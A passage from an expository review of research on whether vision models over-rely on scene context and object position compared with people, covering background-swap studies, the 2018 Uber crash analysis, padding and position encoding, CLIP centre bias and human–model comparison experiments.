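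*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) varies how closely the background is related in meaning to the object, instead of comparing only right and wrong backgrounds, and reports that recognition declines steadily as the two become less related. It also shows each object on black, white and random noise as controls, so the comparison does not depend on how models react to one particular blank background.

If a model learns too little about cows from pictures of cows on grass, more such pictures should not help much. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of training images sixteenfold and found that more images raised accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. When Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained on four times as many images from each familiar site, accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites rose only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent. But networks that scored better on ImageNet tended to have smaller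 gaps, and those trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than those trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the amount of data nor the finer categories explained much of this last difference.

### Companions added and removed

The elephant that Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted into a living room also made the detector miss other objects there. To see how common such effects were, they moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after pasting. They counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below a chosen threshold. Objects that the detector missed or labeled differently lowered this average.

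With the threshold at one half, the pasted object disturbed the other detections at 20.6 per cent of positions, often because it covered other objects. The figure fell to 6.7 per cent when the researchers left out positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of another object, and to 4.5 per cent when they left out any overlap. So an added object can affect the detection of things it does not overlap, but large effects of this kind are uncommon.

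Pasting an elephant into a room adds an unusual object but leaves the objects already there in place. For the elephant, nearly everything changes at once, including its background, the objects around it, its size relative to them and its position in the frame. Pasting also creates sharp edges that ordinary photographs do not have, which Rosenfeld and colleagues list among the possible causes of the detector's mistakes. They also copied objects to another place in the same photograph, which adds no new category to the scene, and the detector still made new mistakes. In one case, it labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

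"The Elephant in the Room" favours interference between features as the explanation. A detector classifies an object using features from a box around it, but pixels outside the box also affect those features. In one example, a detector labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box made no difference, but also blanking the non-cat pixels inside it changed the label to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the label to "dog". Dogs are not usually seen against random noise, so surroundings can change a label even without a regularity for the model to have learned. This makes the elephant weaker evidence for a learned shortcut than it first appears.

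A later test avoided cut edges by using an image generator to paint objects into photographs of streets. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, repeatedly missed a robot in some parts of the road and found it in others. A robot is equally out of place everywhere on a road, so its relation to the scene is unlikely to explain the pattern.

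Singh and colleagues altered no pictures. They sorted ordinary photographs by whether an object's usual companion was present, which is a test of co-occurrence. To find the categories that depended most on a companion, they trained a classifier and took, for each category *b* and possible companion *z*, the ratio

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with both } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average predicted probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

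If the classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.2 when no one is, the ratio of the two averages is 4. On the 20 pairs with the strongest dependence, the classifier scored 66.2 mAP when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent, a typicality gap of 41.7 points.

These were the worst pairs among 171 categories, so the average gap must be smaller. The photographs with and without the companion object also differ in other ways. Skateboards without a rider appear from more varied angles, and some of the objects that the classifier missed were tiny or badly lit. Average precision may widen the gap, because it tends to fall when the object is rare in the test images, and skis without a skier are very rare.

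Singh and colleagues found a similar gap for animal attributes, with scores of 72.2 when the usual companion attribute was present and 19.4 when it was absent. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), an attempt to reproduce the work, mostly confirms this. For example, "long legs" scored 79.8 with its companion, "domestic", and 12.0 without it. The effect was less stable for some other pairs, and for "spots", whose companion is "long legs", the original 18-point gap disappeared.

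### A pedestrian away from a crossing

A machine that acts on what it detects can be dangerous if it assumes where things belong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

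According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the goal the system assigned to that class of object. It assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It assigned a pedestrian no explicit goal unless a crosswalk was nearby. It could still project a pedestrian's path from her movement, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian, because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed.

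| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
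| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

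The system assigned her no goal because of an assumption that engineers wrote into it, so the case is not evidence of a learned shortcut. The NTSB also links the system's failure to classify her to the lack of a crosswalk, but the rules it describes use crosswalks only to assign goals. The NTSB's timeline does not show why the system kept changing her label, and a person walking beside a bicycle might have caused the same problem at a crosswalk.

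The assumption resembles a shortcut in its effect, because it worked for pedestrians in the usual place and failed for one elsewhere. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians outside the usual place. After the crash, Uber changed the software to treat crossing between intersections as a possible goal for a pedestrian and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, software with these and other changes identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

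### Proper use and over-reliance

Defenders of context reply that it is real information and that models would make more mistakes without it. The researchers who ran these experiments mostly agree. Singh and colleagues say that context cannot simply be removed, because it still helps recognition. They want a model that recognises skis without a skier and does no worse when the skier is there. Xiao and colleagues accept that recognising a blurred or distorted object may require its background, and they estimate that backgrounds in ordinary photographs helped recognition far more often than they hurt it.

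For objects that are easy to see, the ideal-observer criterion treats an error caused by the scene as over-reliance on context. Testing for such errors requires showing a model the same object alone, in a congruent scene and in an incongruent one, at several levels of clarity. A model that relies too much on context will correctly name a clear object shown alone but misidentify it in an incongruent scene. Xiao and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared objects and backgrounds, but they did not vary how clear the objects were.

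A model could pass this test and still have learned too little about the objects themselves, which is what worries critics. If easy pictures of cows on grass have taught it little about what cows look like, even a cow in plain view gives it weak evidence, and it is then right to rely on the scene. Such a model would have low accuracy on isolated objects. Xiao and colleagues report one sign of this problem. On objects cut out and placed on black, a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 63.2 per cent, while one trained on the same number of images with random backgrounds scored 74.9 per cent. Part of that difference may arise because the second network was trained on cut-out objects.

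## Whether models depend on where an object appears in the image

Swapping a background or adding a companion object changes an object's surroundings. Researchers can test absolute location separately by moving an object around a plain picture and changing nothing else. Many objects have a usual place in a person's visual field, such as the upper part for a lamp, and both behaviour and brain activity show an advantage for objects that appear there. A vision model might share that advantage. It might also have a centre bias, doing better with any object near the middle of the picture, whatever its usual place, because photographers tend to put their subjects there.

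### How a convolutional network registers position

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so in principle it should respond to a wheel in the lower left exactly as it does to the same wheel in the upper right.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether the features of convolutional networks really lack information about position. They took VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks already trained to classify photographs, and left their filters unchanged. They added one small layer and trained it to turn the networks' features into a fixed pattern that brightened steadily from one side of the picture to the other. The target was the same for every photograph, so the layer could reproduce it only if the features contained some information about position. They scored how well the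 rank order of the layer's output matched the target's, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

The extra layer scored 0.01 when given only the pixels of photographs, 0.74 when given VGG16's features and 0.93 when given ResNet-152's. On plain white images, the scores rose to 0.87 with VGG16 and 0.99 with ResNet-152, so the position information did not come from what the photographs showed.

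Much of this position information comes from the image's borders. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels extends past the image when it is centred on an edge pixel, so most networks surround the image with a ring of zeros, called padding. In a white image where every pixel has the value 1, a filter that averages nine pixels gives 1 away from the border. At an edge, three of the nine pixels are padding, so the filter gives 6/9, and in a corner it gives 4/9. The next layer averages these results, so a position one step in from the edge now gives 8/9. Each additional layer carries the difference further inwards, until features far from the border also vary with position.

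When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. When they ran the extra layer on raw pixels, padding it with a ring of zeros raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27. VGG16 had learned its filters with padding, so part of the fall may only mean that the filters worked less well without it. But padding also mattered when they trained networks from scratch to label every pixel of a photograph with a category. The network with padding scored 23.1 out of 100 for the overlap between its regions and the true ones, compared with 12.3 for the network without it.

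Geirhos and colleagues thought that a convolutional design would have prevented their star and moon network from learning position as a shortcut, but that is doubtful for a network with padding. Still, the extra layer was trained specifically to find position, whereas training favors a classifier's use of position only if position helps it classify the training pictures.

### The middle of the photograph

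Attending to the middle of the image helps models recognise objects in ordinary photographs. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured where the labelled objects in ImageNet lie. Most are close to the centre of the picture, very few are in the corners, and the average object fills about half of the image. The usual test procedure strengthens this pattern by cropping each picture to its central part.

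Photographers' habit of centring their subjects also obscures where things usually appear. An aeroplane is high in the view of someone standing on the ground, but in the middle of the frame when a photographer aims at it. Training on such pictures therefore gives a model less information than a person gets about where each category usually appears, and pushes it more towards favouring the centre for all of them.

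### Where people recognise objects best

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. They cut 80 objects out of COCO photographs, five from each of 16 categories such as aeroplanes, cats, kites and refrigerators, and placed them on a plain grey background. On each trial, one object appeared for 40 milliseconds at one position on a 5 by 5 grid, followed by a mask of coloured shapes. The participant then had about two seconds to click on one of the 16 category names. Each of the 30 participants saw every object once in every position, which took 2,000 trials and three hours.

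For each category, the researchers calculated the share of correct answers at each of the 25 positions and called the result an accuracy map. In the maps averaged over all participants, each cell combines 150 trials, from 30 people who each saw five objects.

If people learn where objects belong, these maps should resemble maps of where the objects occur. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in a preprint of *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, compared them with the positions of the same categories in COCO photographs and found a correlation of 0.56. But a centre bias could explain much of this correlation. People see best at the centre of their gaze, and photographers centre their subjects, so the two maps would resemble each other for almost any object.

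The published study removes most of this problem by comparing categories with one another. For each of the 120 pairs of its 16 categories, Lu and colleagues measured the difference as one minus the correlation between the two accuracy maps. The differences from one half of the participants predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.67 after an adjustment for the smaller groups. If people had only the same centre bias for every category, the differences would be noise and one half would not predict the other.

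People therefore recognise different categories best in different places. Whether the objects were alive accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these differences, and their real-world size for about 4 per cent. The spikiness of their outlines did not explain a significant share.

It is less certain that these patterns come from learning where objects usually appear. With only five pictures per category, a distinctive part of an object could by itself make accuracy vary with position. For example, a giraffe's head is at the top of its body, so it is closest to the centre of gaze when the giraffe is low on the grid. Higher accuracy could also reflect a habit of answering "aeroplane" whenever something flashes near the top, rather than better vision. But the experiment gave people no reason to keep such a habit, because every category appeared equally often in every position and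 participants learned the right answer after each trial.

One result in the preprint supports the learning account. Categories with a more fixed place in photographs had a larger ratio between their best and worst positions, but there were only 16 categories, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for this relationship barely excluded zero.

### A network without shared filters

Lu and colleagues built their all-topographic network to see what a model needs in order to behave like their participants. In this network each unit learns its own filter, so the upper part of the picture can have different feature detectors from the lower part. The units lie on a flat sheet, as neurons do in the cortex, and training penalises differences between neighbours:

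$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{smoothness}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second is the average cosine distance between the filters of neighbouring units, which is zero when two filters have the same pattern. The number α sets the weight of this smoothness term. At α = 0 this term disappears and every unit learns independently, which gives a locally connected network.

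The researchers trained five copies of each network on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. They then placed cut-out objects at the 25 grid positions and compared the networks' accuracy maps with those of people. The last row of the table gives the agreement between two halves of the participants, which is roughly the best score a model could reach.

| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Match with people's maps | Match with people's differences between categories |
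|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected, α = 0 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-topographic, α = 1 | 0.345 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-topographic, α = 10 | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-topographic, α = 100 | 0.358 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| People, half against half | | 0.869 | 0.667 |

The convolutional network classified objects best but matched people least. Lu and colleagues attribute its small match to its final layer, which has separate connections for each position. Removing shared filters more than doubled the match with people's maps. Adding smoothness improved that match further and, at the two higher settings, roughly doubled the match with the differences between categories.

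Accuracy on ordinary photographs was about 7 points lower, 0.36 against 0.43. This is probably weak evidence about how useful location is as a cue. A shared filter learns to detect wheels from every wheel in the training set, while a unit with its own filter learns only from the wheels that appeared in its part of the picture.

Two further experiments link the all-topographic network's behaviour to its training photographs. Its most varied feature detectors were in the centre of the sheet, although nothing in the design favours the centre. When the researchers shifted every training picture towards the bottom right, the region of varied detectors shifted too, and the network matched people less well. Disabling a quarter of the units in the first layer of the α = 10 network reduced accuracy from 0.36 to 0.29 when the researchers chose the regions with the least varied detectors, and to 0.10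 when they chose those with the most varied. The network had concentrated its capacity where objects appear, much as Kaiser and colleagues propose that the cortex does.

The convolutional network may still be able to learn where a category belongs, despite its poor match. Lu and colleagues made a small training set of nine categories, each of which appeared in its own position 62.5 per cent of the time, and they report that all the types of network could in principle learn such a regularity. Such regularities seem to be much weaker in ordinary photographs.

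The comparison with people is also imperfect. The networks were shown 500 objects per category instead of five, with no mask, and the objects could cover a larger part of the grid because accuracy was otherwise very low. Even the closest network scored only 0.33 for its match with people's maps, out of a possible 0.87.

### Moving objects around in pictures with backgrounds

Most tests of widely used models measure only how much accuracy they lose as an object moves. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) pasted objects from 62 categories onto uncluttered backgrounds, at 441 positions on a grid. Each object took up a fifth of the picture. At the outermost positions, part of the object lay outside the frame, up to three-quarters of it in the corners, so any viewer would lose some accuracy near the edges.

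Vision transformers kept more of their best accuracy when objects were near the edges of the image than convolutional networks that were about equally good on ImageNet. Yung and colleagues suggest that zero padding explains the difference. Vision transformers don't use it; they divide an image into patches and combine information across them. CLIP was slightly less sensitive to location than a ResNet-50 that scored over 10 points higher on ImageNet. All these models are at least five years old, and the results are averages over all categories.

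Fatima and colleagues varied both the location and the background of objects. They cut out a rectangle around each ImageNet object and filled the hole. They then pasted the rectangle, at one of three sizes, in the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from another picture. The table gives the percentage of objects that ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional network, classified correctly.

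| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| 9/64 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| 1/4 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |

Moving an object to the corner lowered the model's score by 3 to 10 points, while a random background lowered it by 12 to 40. The effect of the background depended most on the object's size. For objects in the centre, a random background lowered the score by 39.5 points for the smallest objects and 12.4 for the largest.

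Fatima and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the background when an object is small and far from the centre. Their figures support the claim about size much better than the claim about position. For the largest objects, a random background lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 12.4 points in the centre and 15.6 in the corner. For the smallest, it lowered accuracy by 39.5 points in the centre and 35.2 in the corner, although the drop in the corner left accuracy so low that it could not have fallen much further.

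Position mattered more when the background was especially misleading. In a harder version of the test, the researchers took objects from ten classes that models recognise mainly by the object itself, nine of them dog breeds. They put these objects on backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt often recognises even with the object removed, such as snorkel and volleyball. ConvNeXt correctly classified 45.4 per cent of the largest objects when they were in the centre and 17.0 per cent when they were in the corner. With backgrounds from the objects' own classes, it classified 83.2 per cent correctly in the centre and 79.8 per cent in the corner. Position had much smaller effects on the four other models at this size, and one of them, CoAtNet, was more accurate when the object was in the corner.

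How a network is trained can matter as much as its design. With random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures lost less than 2 points when the object was in the corner, at every size. Another ResNet-50, trained on pictures that had been partly erased, blended together or spliced, was about 4 points better on ordinary ImageNet photographs but lost between 9 and 13 points in the corner.

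A link between position and background also appears in unaltered categories. ConvNeXt was somewhat better at naming pictures with the object removed when they came from classes whose objects tend to be small and off centre, as one would expect if the model learns less about such objects. However, the correlation was weak, and some classes are harder to recognise than others.

*Corner Cases* used only the top right corner and averaged over all classes, so it did not separate objects that could reasonably appear there, such as aeroplanes, from objects that could not, such as ships. The pasted rectangles also have visible borders and contain some of the object's original surroundings, which could affect a model in either position.

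### Objects off centre in CLIP

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a far larger effect. They tested 17 CLIP-type models on 418 photographs, each showing a table or chair with a smaller object on it, under it or beside it. The models had to choose between four descriptions, which named the small object, the furniture, both (always the right answer), or something wrong.

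An object counted as central if it was on the furniture and as off centre otherwise. Every model did worse with the objects off centre. The smallest drop was 17.5 percentage points, for a version of CLIP that fell from 94.2 to 76.7 per cent, and the largest was 56.0 points.

These gaps do not measure position alone, because moving a pot from a chair to the floor also changes its relation to the chair and its surroundings. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right description for only 10.5 per cent of the off-centre pictures, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have systematically scored one of the wrong descriptions higher. In the example that Chew and colleagues show, a model gives the highest score to "a chair", which leaves out the pot beside it.

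To isolate position, Chew and colleagues placed a single small picture of a garment, a dish, or an animal or vehicle on a textured background. The picture was always the same size and appeared either in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid or in the outer ring. The accuracy gap between the two positions shrank to between 2.1 and 4.5 points for the four models they report. Accuracy was low in both positions, never above about 35 per cent, which leaves less room for a gap. A gap remained, however, when they enlarged the objects.

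Position alone therefore lowers CLIP's accuracy by a few points, and the large losses occur when an off-centre object appears alongside a bigger one in the middle. The researchers traced this to the last step of processing. Many versions of CLIP combine information from all parts of the picture into one summary, which draws mostly on the central patches. In the examples they examined, other patches still carried information about the objects near the edges. Rebalancing that last step recovered some of the lost accuracy, which supports their explanation.

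### Vision-language models on a 9 by 9 grid

Not all models that answer questions in sentences favour the centre. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed a single square, circle, triangle or star in each of the 81 cells of a 9 by 9 grid in turn. They also varied its colour and whether it looked matte or glossy, making 5,832 pictures in all. They then asked models to name one property at a time from a list of options.

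LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in 97 per cent of the pictures. Its accuracy was 83 and 90 per cent in the two top corners and 100 per cent in almost every cell at the bottom. The model receives an image as a sequence of pieces, and Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that it relies more on the last ones. But when they asked the model about the object's finish, its accuracy fell from 81 per cent near the centre to 45 per cent, about the level of guessing, towards the corners. Molmo, a model of similar size, named shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right cell.

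The image positions where a model performs poorly vary by model and, within one model, by question. These weak positions cannot reflect knowledge of where objects belong, because a triangle has no usual place. The models date from 2024 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters, so later models may have different weak positions or none.

Rizzoli and colleagues asked people and models to say where a yellow star was, such as "top left" or "center". People agreed with the researchers' division of the grid 73 per cent of the time, more than any of the models. This task tests the ability to describe a position, and a model could fail it but still recognise the star equally well everywhere. The study did not test people on naming shapes at different positions.

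### Each category's usual place

Of these experiments, only the one by Lu and colleagues compares a model's separate maps for each category with people's, so only it can show whether a model shares the human pattern. Its ordinary convolutional network shared almost none of that pattern, with a match of 0.02 out of a possible 0.67. The networks without shared filters did better, but the best reached only 0.19.

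One version of the all-topographic network learned without labels. It was trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph, and the researchers added category names only at the end. It matched people's accuracy maps almost as well as the version trained on labels, scoring 0.27 against 0.31, but its match with people's differences between categories was slightly below zero. A model can therefore resemble people fairly well on average by favouring the same region for every object. Lu and colleagues suspect that heavy cropping of the training pictures destroyed the information about where each kind of object belongs.

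The larger tests also can't settle whether CLIP, vision transformers or question-answering models expect objects in their usual places. Researchers would have to measure the gap in accuracy between typical and atypical locations for each category. For aeroplanes, this would be accuracy high in the picture minus accuracy low in it, and for carpets the reverse. Both gaps would be positive if a model had a human-like preference and near zero if it had a centre bias. On present evidence, trained models are sensitive to position, often most strongly at the edges, but there is little sign that they expect particular objects in particular parts of the image.

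That is not necessarily a defect. The human advantage appeared when people saw an object for only 40 milliseconds, and a model given a clear image of an aeroplane has little need for information about where aeroplanes usually appear.

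## Whether models lose more than people when the scene is wrong

People and vision models both recognise objects less well in an incongruent scene. To show that models depend too much on context, critics need evidence that models' recognition drops more than people's on the same pictures. Several studies have made this comparison, and the result varies with the model and with how long people see the picture. Almost all tested networks built before 2025, so their scores do not measure current models.

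### The same pictures for people and a network

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested VGG16 on 40 pairs of pictures that psychologists had already used in experiments with people. Each pair showed an object in a suitable scene and an unsuitable one. For example, VGG16 gave "hatchet" a high probability when the hatchet was in a forest and a low one when it was in a supermarket.

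Across all the pairs, VGG16's first answer was right 27 percentage points less often in the unsuitable scenes, and the right name was among its five best guesses 20 points less often. People's accuracy fell by 14 points in an earlier naming experiment by Davenport and Potter and by 13 in another by Munneke and colleagues. Jacob and colleagues compared the model's losses with these results and concluded that deep networks are more susceptible to context than people are.

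That conclusion is based on very few pictures. With 40 pairs, a loss of 27 points is a net loss of about 11 pictures, and a loss of 14 points would be between five and six. Jacob and colleagues also note that the usual significance tests are hard to apply, because the human scores vary from person to person while the network's vary from scene to scene. The tasks were also different. People typed any name they liked after seeing the picture for less than a tenth of a second, while VGG16 received the whole picture and chose from a fixed list of 1,000 categories.

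VGG16 probably did lose more than people, but the claim that it lost twice as much also depends on which human experiment is used for comparison. The 13-point human loss matches the second experiment by Munneke and colleagues, which used colourless pictures. With the original colour pictures, people lost 21.4 points, not much less than VGG16's 27.

### Deeper networks and longer looks

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested whether the number of layers in a network changes its dependence on the background in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*. They placed objects from 27 categories on a plain white background, in a congruent scene or in an incongruent one. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then clicked on one of 27 names. Seven versions of ResNet, with 6 to 152 layers, classified objects in the same three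 conditions.

People did best with the white background, less well in congruent scenes and worst in incongruent ones. The networks also did worst in incongruent scenes, but they did at least as well in congruent scenes as on white, and the 6-layer network did better. The drop from congruent to incongruent scenes was largest for the networks with 6 and 10 layers, and it shrank as the networks got deeper. The deepest networks did about equally well with all three backgrounds.

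Seijdel and colleagues then added visual noise to find out which parts of the picture the networks were using. Noise on the object lowered accuracy modestly in congruent scenes but severely in incongruent ones, so the networks must have been relying partly on the scene. Noise on the background raised accuracy in incongruent scenes because it weakened the misleading evidence. In another test, they slid a grey patch across each picture and measured how much the score for the right category fell. Covering the background lowered the score less in the deeper networks.

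The researchers concluded that a deep enough network learns to pick out the object's features without a separate step that cuts the object out of the scene. Training results support this. Shallow networks learned faster from objects that the researchers had already cut out than from objects in scenes, but this advantage soon disappeared for deeper networks.

The study is better evidence about depth than about how networks differ from people, because the people saw smaller objects in any of nine places, while the networks received larger ones in the centre.

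Extra layers may help a network in the same way that extra time helps a person. The brain can process the same image repeatedly, passing information back and forth between areas, and a mask interrupts this. Seijdel and colleagues also tested a network that reuses its own layers in a similar way, and its results resembled those of a deeper ResNet. But this network differed in several other ways from the simpler one they compared it with, so the reuse may not have caused the resemblance.

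The evidence that people benefit from the extra time is clearer. In *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), people viewed rotated objects with no background, so scene context played no part. When they saw an object for 40 milliseconds, followed by a mask, they chose the correct name from two options 69.8 per cent of the time, close to the 67.1 per cent average for five image-recognition networks. With no time limit, people scored 98.9 per cent. If extra time also helps people with incongruent scenes, tests that use brief glimpses underestimate how well they recognise objects in such scenes in ordinary life.

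### Floating, misplaced and enlarged objects

The pictures in these comparisons differ only in whether the scene suits the object. Bomatter and colleagues used simulated apartments to separate several ways a placement can be wrong. Their dataset has 15,773 images of objects from 36 categories, set in seven apartments with five rooms each. To choose unlikely places, they asked four people where each object would normally be and then put it somewhere else, for example placing a microwave in a bathroom.

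Four hundred people recruited online took the human test. For each picture, they saw a box marking where the object would appear, saw the picture for 200 milliseconds, and then typed one word for the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched a name given by other people who had viewed the object in its normal place with no time limit. No one saw the same room twice or more than one object from a category, so people could not learn the answers from earlier pictures.

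| Condition | Images | Effect on people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal place | 2,309 | basis for comparison |
| Surroundings replaced with grey or noise | 2,309 | lower, especially for small objects |
| Lifted 25 centimetres into the air | 2,934 | lower; for small objects, slightly worse than no surroundings |
| On an unlikely surface | 1,453 | lower, much as for lifted objects |
| Two to four times normal size | 5,858 | lower, although larger objects are usually easier |
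| In an unlikely place and unsupported | 910 | much lower; for small objects, far worse than no surroundings |

People recognized lifted objects less accurately even though the room barely changed, so they were responding to an object's relation to its support as well as to the kind of room. The result for enlarged objects agrees with an experiment by Biederman and colleagues in which wrong size impaired detection more than any other violation.

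Bomatter and colleagues ran four models on the same scenes. CATNet analyses the object and the whole scene side by side and combines them. Faster R-CNN is a detector, which the researchers adapted by giving it the correct box around each object. DenseNet is a classifier that received only the cropped object with a few pixels around it. The fourth, their own model, weighs the object against the scene according to its confidence. The researchers trained all four on ordinary photographs, using the 16 categories shared with the apartments, so the models had far fewer possible answers than people did.

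Because of these differences, the researchers correlated each model's accuracy with people's across 12 combinations of object size (smaller or larger) and context. The correlation was 0.36 for CATNet, 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.89 for their own model.

The 0.89 correlation does not show that the researchers' model handles context as people do, although they take it as a sign of this. DenseNet received almost no context and still reached 0.66, probably because small objects are harder for both people and models. A version of the researchers' model that answered from the cropped object alone also reached 0.89, so a model can match the human pattern very well without using the scene to choose its answer.

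### Objects pasted into photographs

The same study tests directly whether models lose more accuracy than people in incongruent scenes, using a second set of 2,259 images with objects from 55 categories. Some images show the object in its original photograph, some show it with almost nothing around it, and the rest show it pasted into a congruent or incongruent scene. The table gives accuracy in congruent scenes minus accuracy in incongruent ones, in percentage points. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees.

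| Size of object | People | CATNet | Faster R-CNN | DenseNet, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| 1.75 to 2.25 | 26.3 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 27.2 | 46.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| 7 to 9 | 11.7 | 31.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

At every size, CATNet lost more than people and Faster R-CNN lost less. The model that Bomatter and colleagues built also lost more than people at every size, between 21 and 40 points. Of these older networks, the two designed to combine object and scene thus depended more on the scene than people did, and Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, depended on it less.

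A model's loss can be small even when it recognises objects poorly. For the smallest objects, Faster R-CNN and people both scored 5.9 per cent in incongruent scenes. Faster R-CNN lost less only because it scored lower in congruent scenes, at 10.9 per cent against people's 18.8. Scores this low also leave little room to fall, which may be why people lost less on the smallest objects than on medium-sized ones.

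Ignoring the scene helped DenseNet in incongruent scenes, where it beat people at every object size, scoring 63.5 per cent against 59.0 for the largest objects. But when the smallest objects were in their original photographs, DenseNet named 13.1 per cent of them and people named 56.0. People could often work out what a tiny object was from its surroundings, which DenseNet did not have.

People gained most from the scene when the object was hard to see, as an ideal observer would. The original surroundings raised their scores by 45.9 points when the object was smallest and by 11.3 when it was largest. But even with the largest objects, people scored 77.4 per cent with almost nothing around the object and 59.0 per cent in an incongruent scene. Pasting the object into a scene may account for some of that 18-point loss, since people scored only 70.7 per cent when the object was pasted into a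 congruent one. The rest of the loss suggests that the wrong scene can mislead people about a fairly large object, at least when they see it only briefly.

### Large objects that people miss

People can also depend on context more than networks do when they have time to move their eyes. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 people one second to search a computer-generated scene for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Half of the scenes contained the object. In a third of those, it was three to four times too large for its surroundings but in its usual place.

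People were worse at finding objects that were too large for the scene, even though larger objects should be easier to find. Their sensitivity (*d′*) fell from 2.09 for normal objects to 1.68 for enlarged ones. The problem was the object's size relative to the scene, because when the whole picture was enlarged, so that a toothbrush was just as big but in proportion to the sink, people found it almost every time.

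People often looked straight at the objects they missed. When their gaze came within two degrees of the object, they missed 24 per cent of the enlarged objects and 12 per cent of the normal ones. The enlarged objects were not hard to identify, either. A separate group of 105 people named them on a plain grey background, and the difference in misses was just as large for the 30 objects that more than 80 per cent of this group named correctly.

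This is stronger evidence of over-reliance on context than the brief-glimpse experiments, because the object was large, recognisable and sometimes at the centre of gaze. But people were searching in a hurry, and may have passed over a giant toothbrush because they were looking for something small, without mistaking it for another object. Their disadvantage also shrank in the last of five blocks of trials, so they seem to have learned to expect objects of the wrong size.

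Eckstein and colleagues tested three detectors, including Faster R-CNN, on 12 of the scenes from the experiment and 31 others. The detectors gave the enlarged objects probabilities at least as high as the normal-sized ones, so they were not using relative size the way people did.

Ignoring relative size could also lead a model to mistake one object for another. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN labeled a computer keyboard near a hand as a mobile phone, with a probability of 0.5. The keyboard was about five times as large as the hand, far too large to be a phone. People who had a second to look at such pictures seldom made this kind of mistake. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant objects because they quickly dismiss anything of an implausible size, and that this is usually a good strategy because such objects are rare.

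Faster R-CNN's losses were small in both studies partly because it used less information from the scene than people did. The small losses are therefore not evidence of better scene understanding.

### Where context sits inside a network

The scene can affect a network's answer because it is part of the picture. Training can also make context part of how the network represents the object itself. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how similarly a layer represents two pictures by correlating the two lists.

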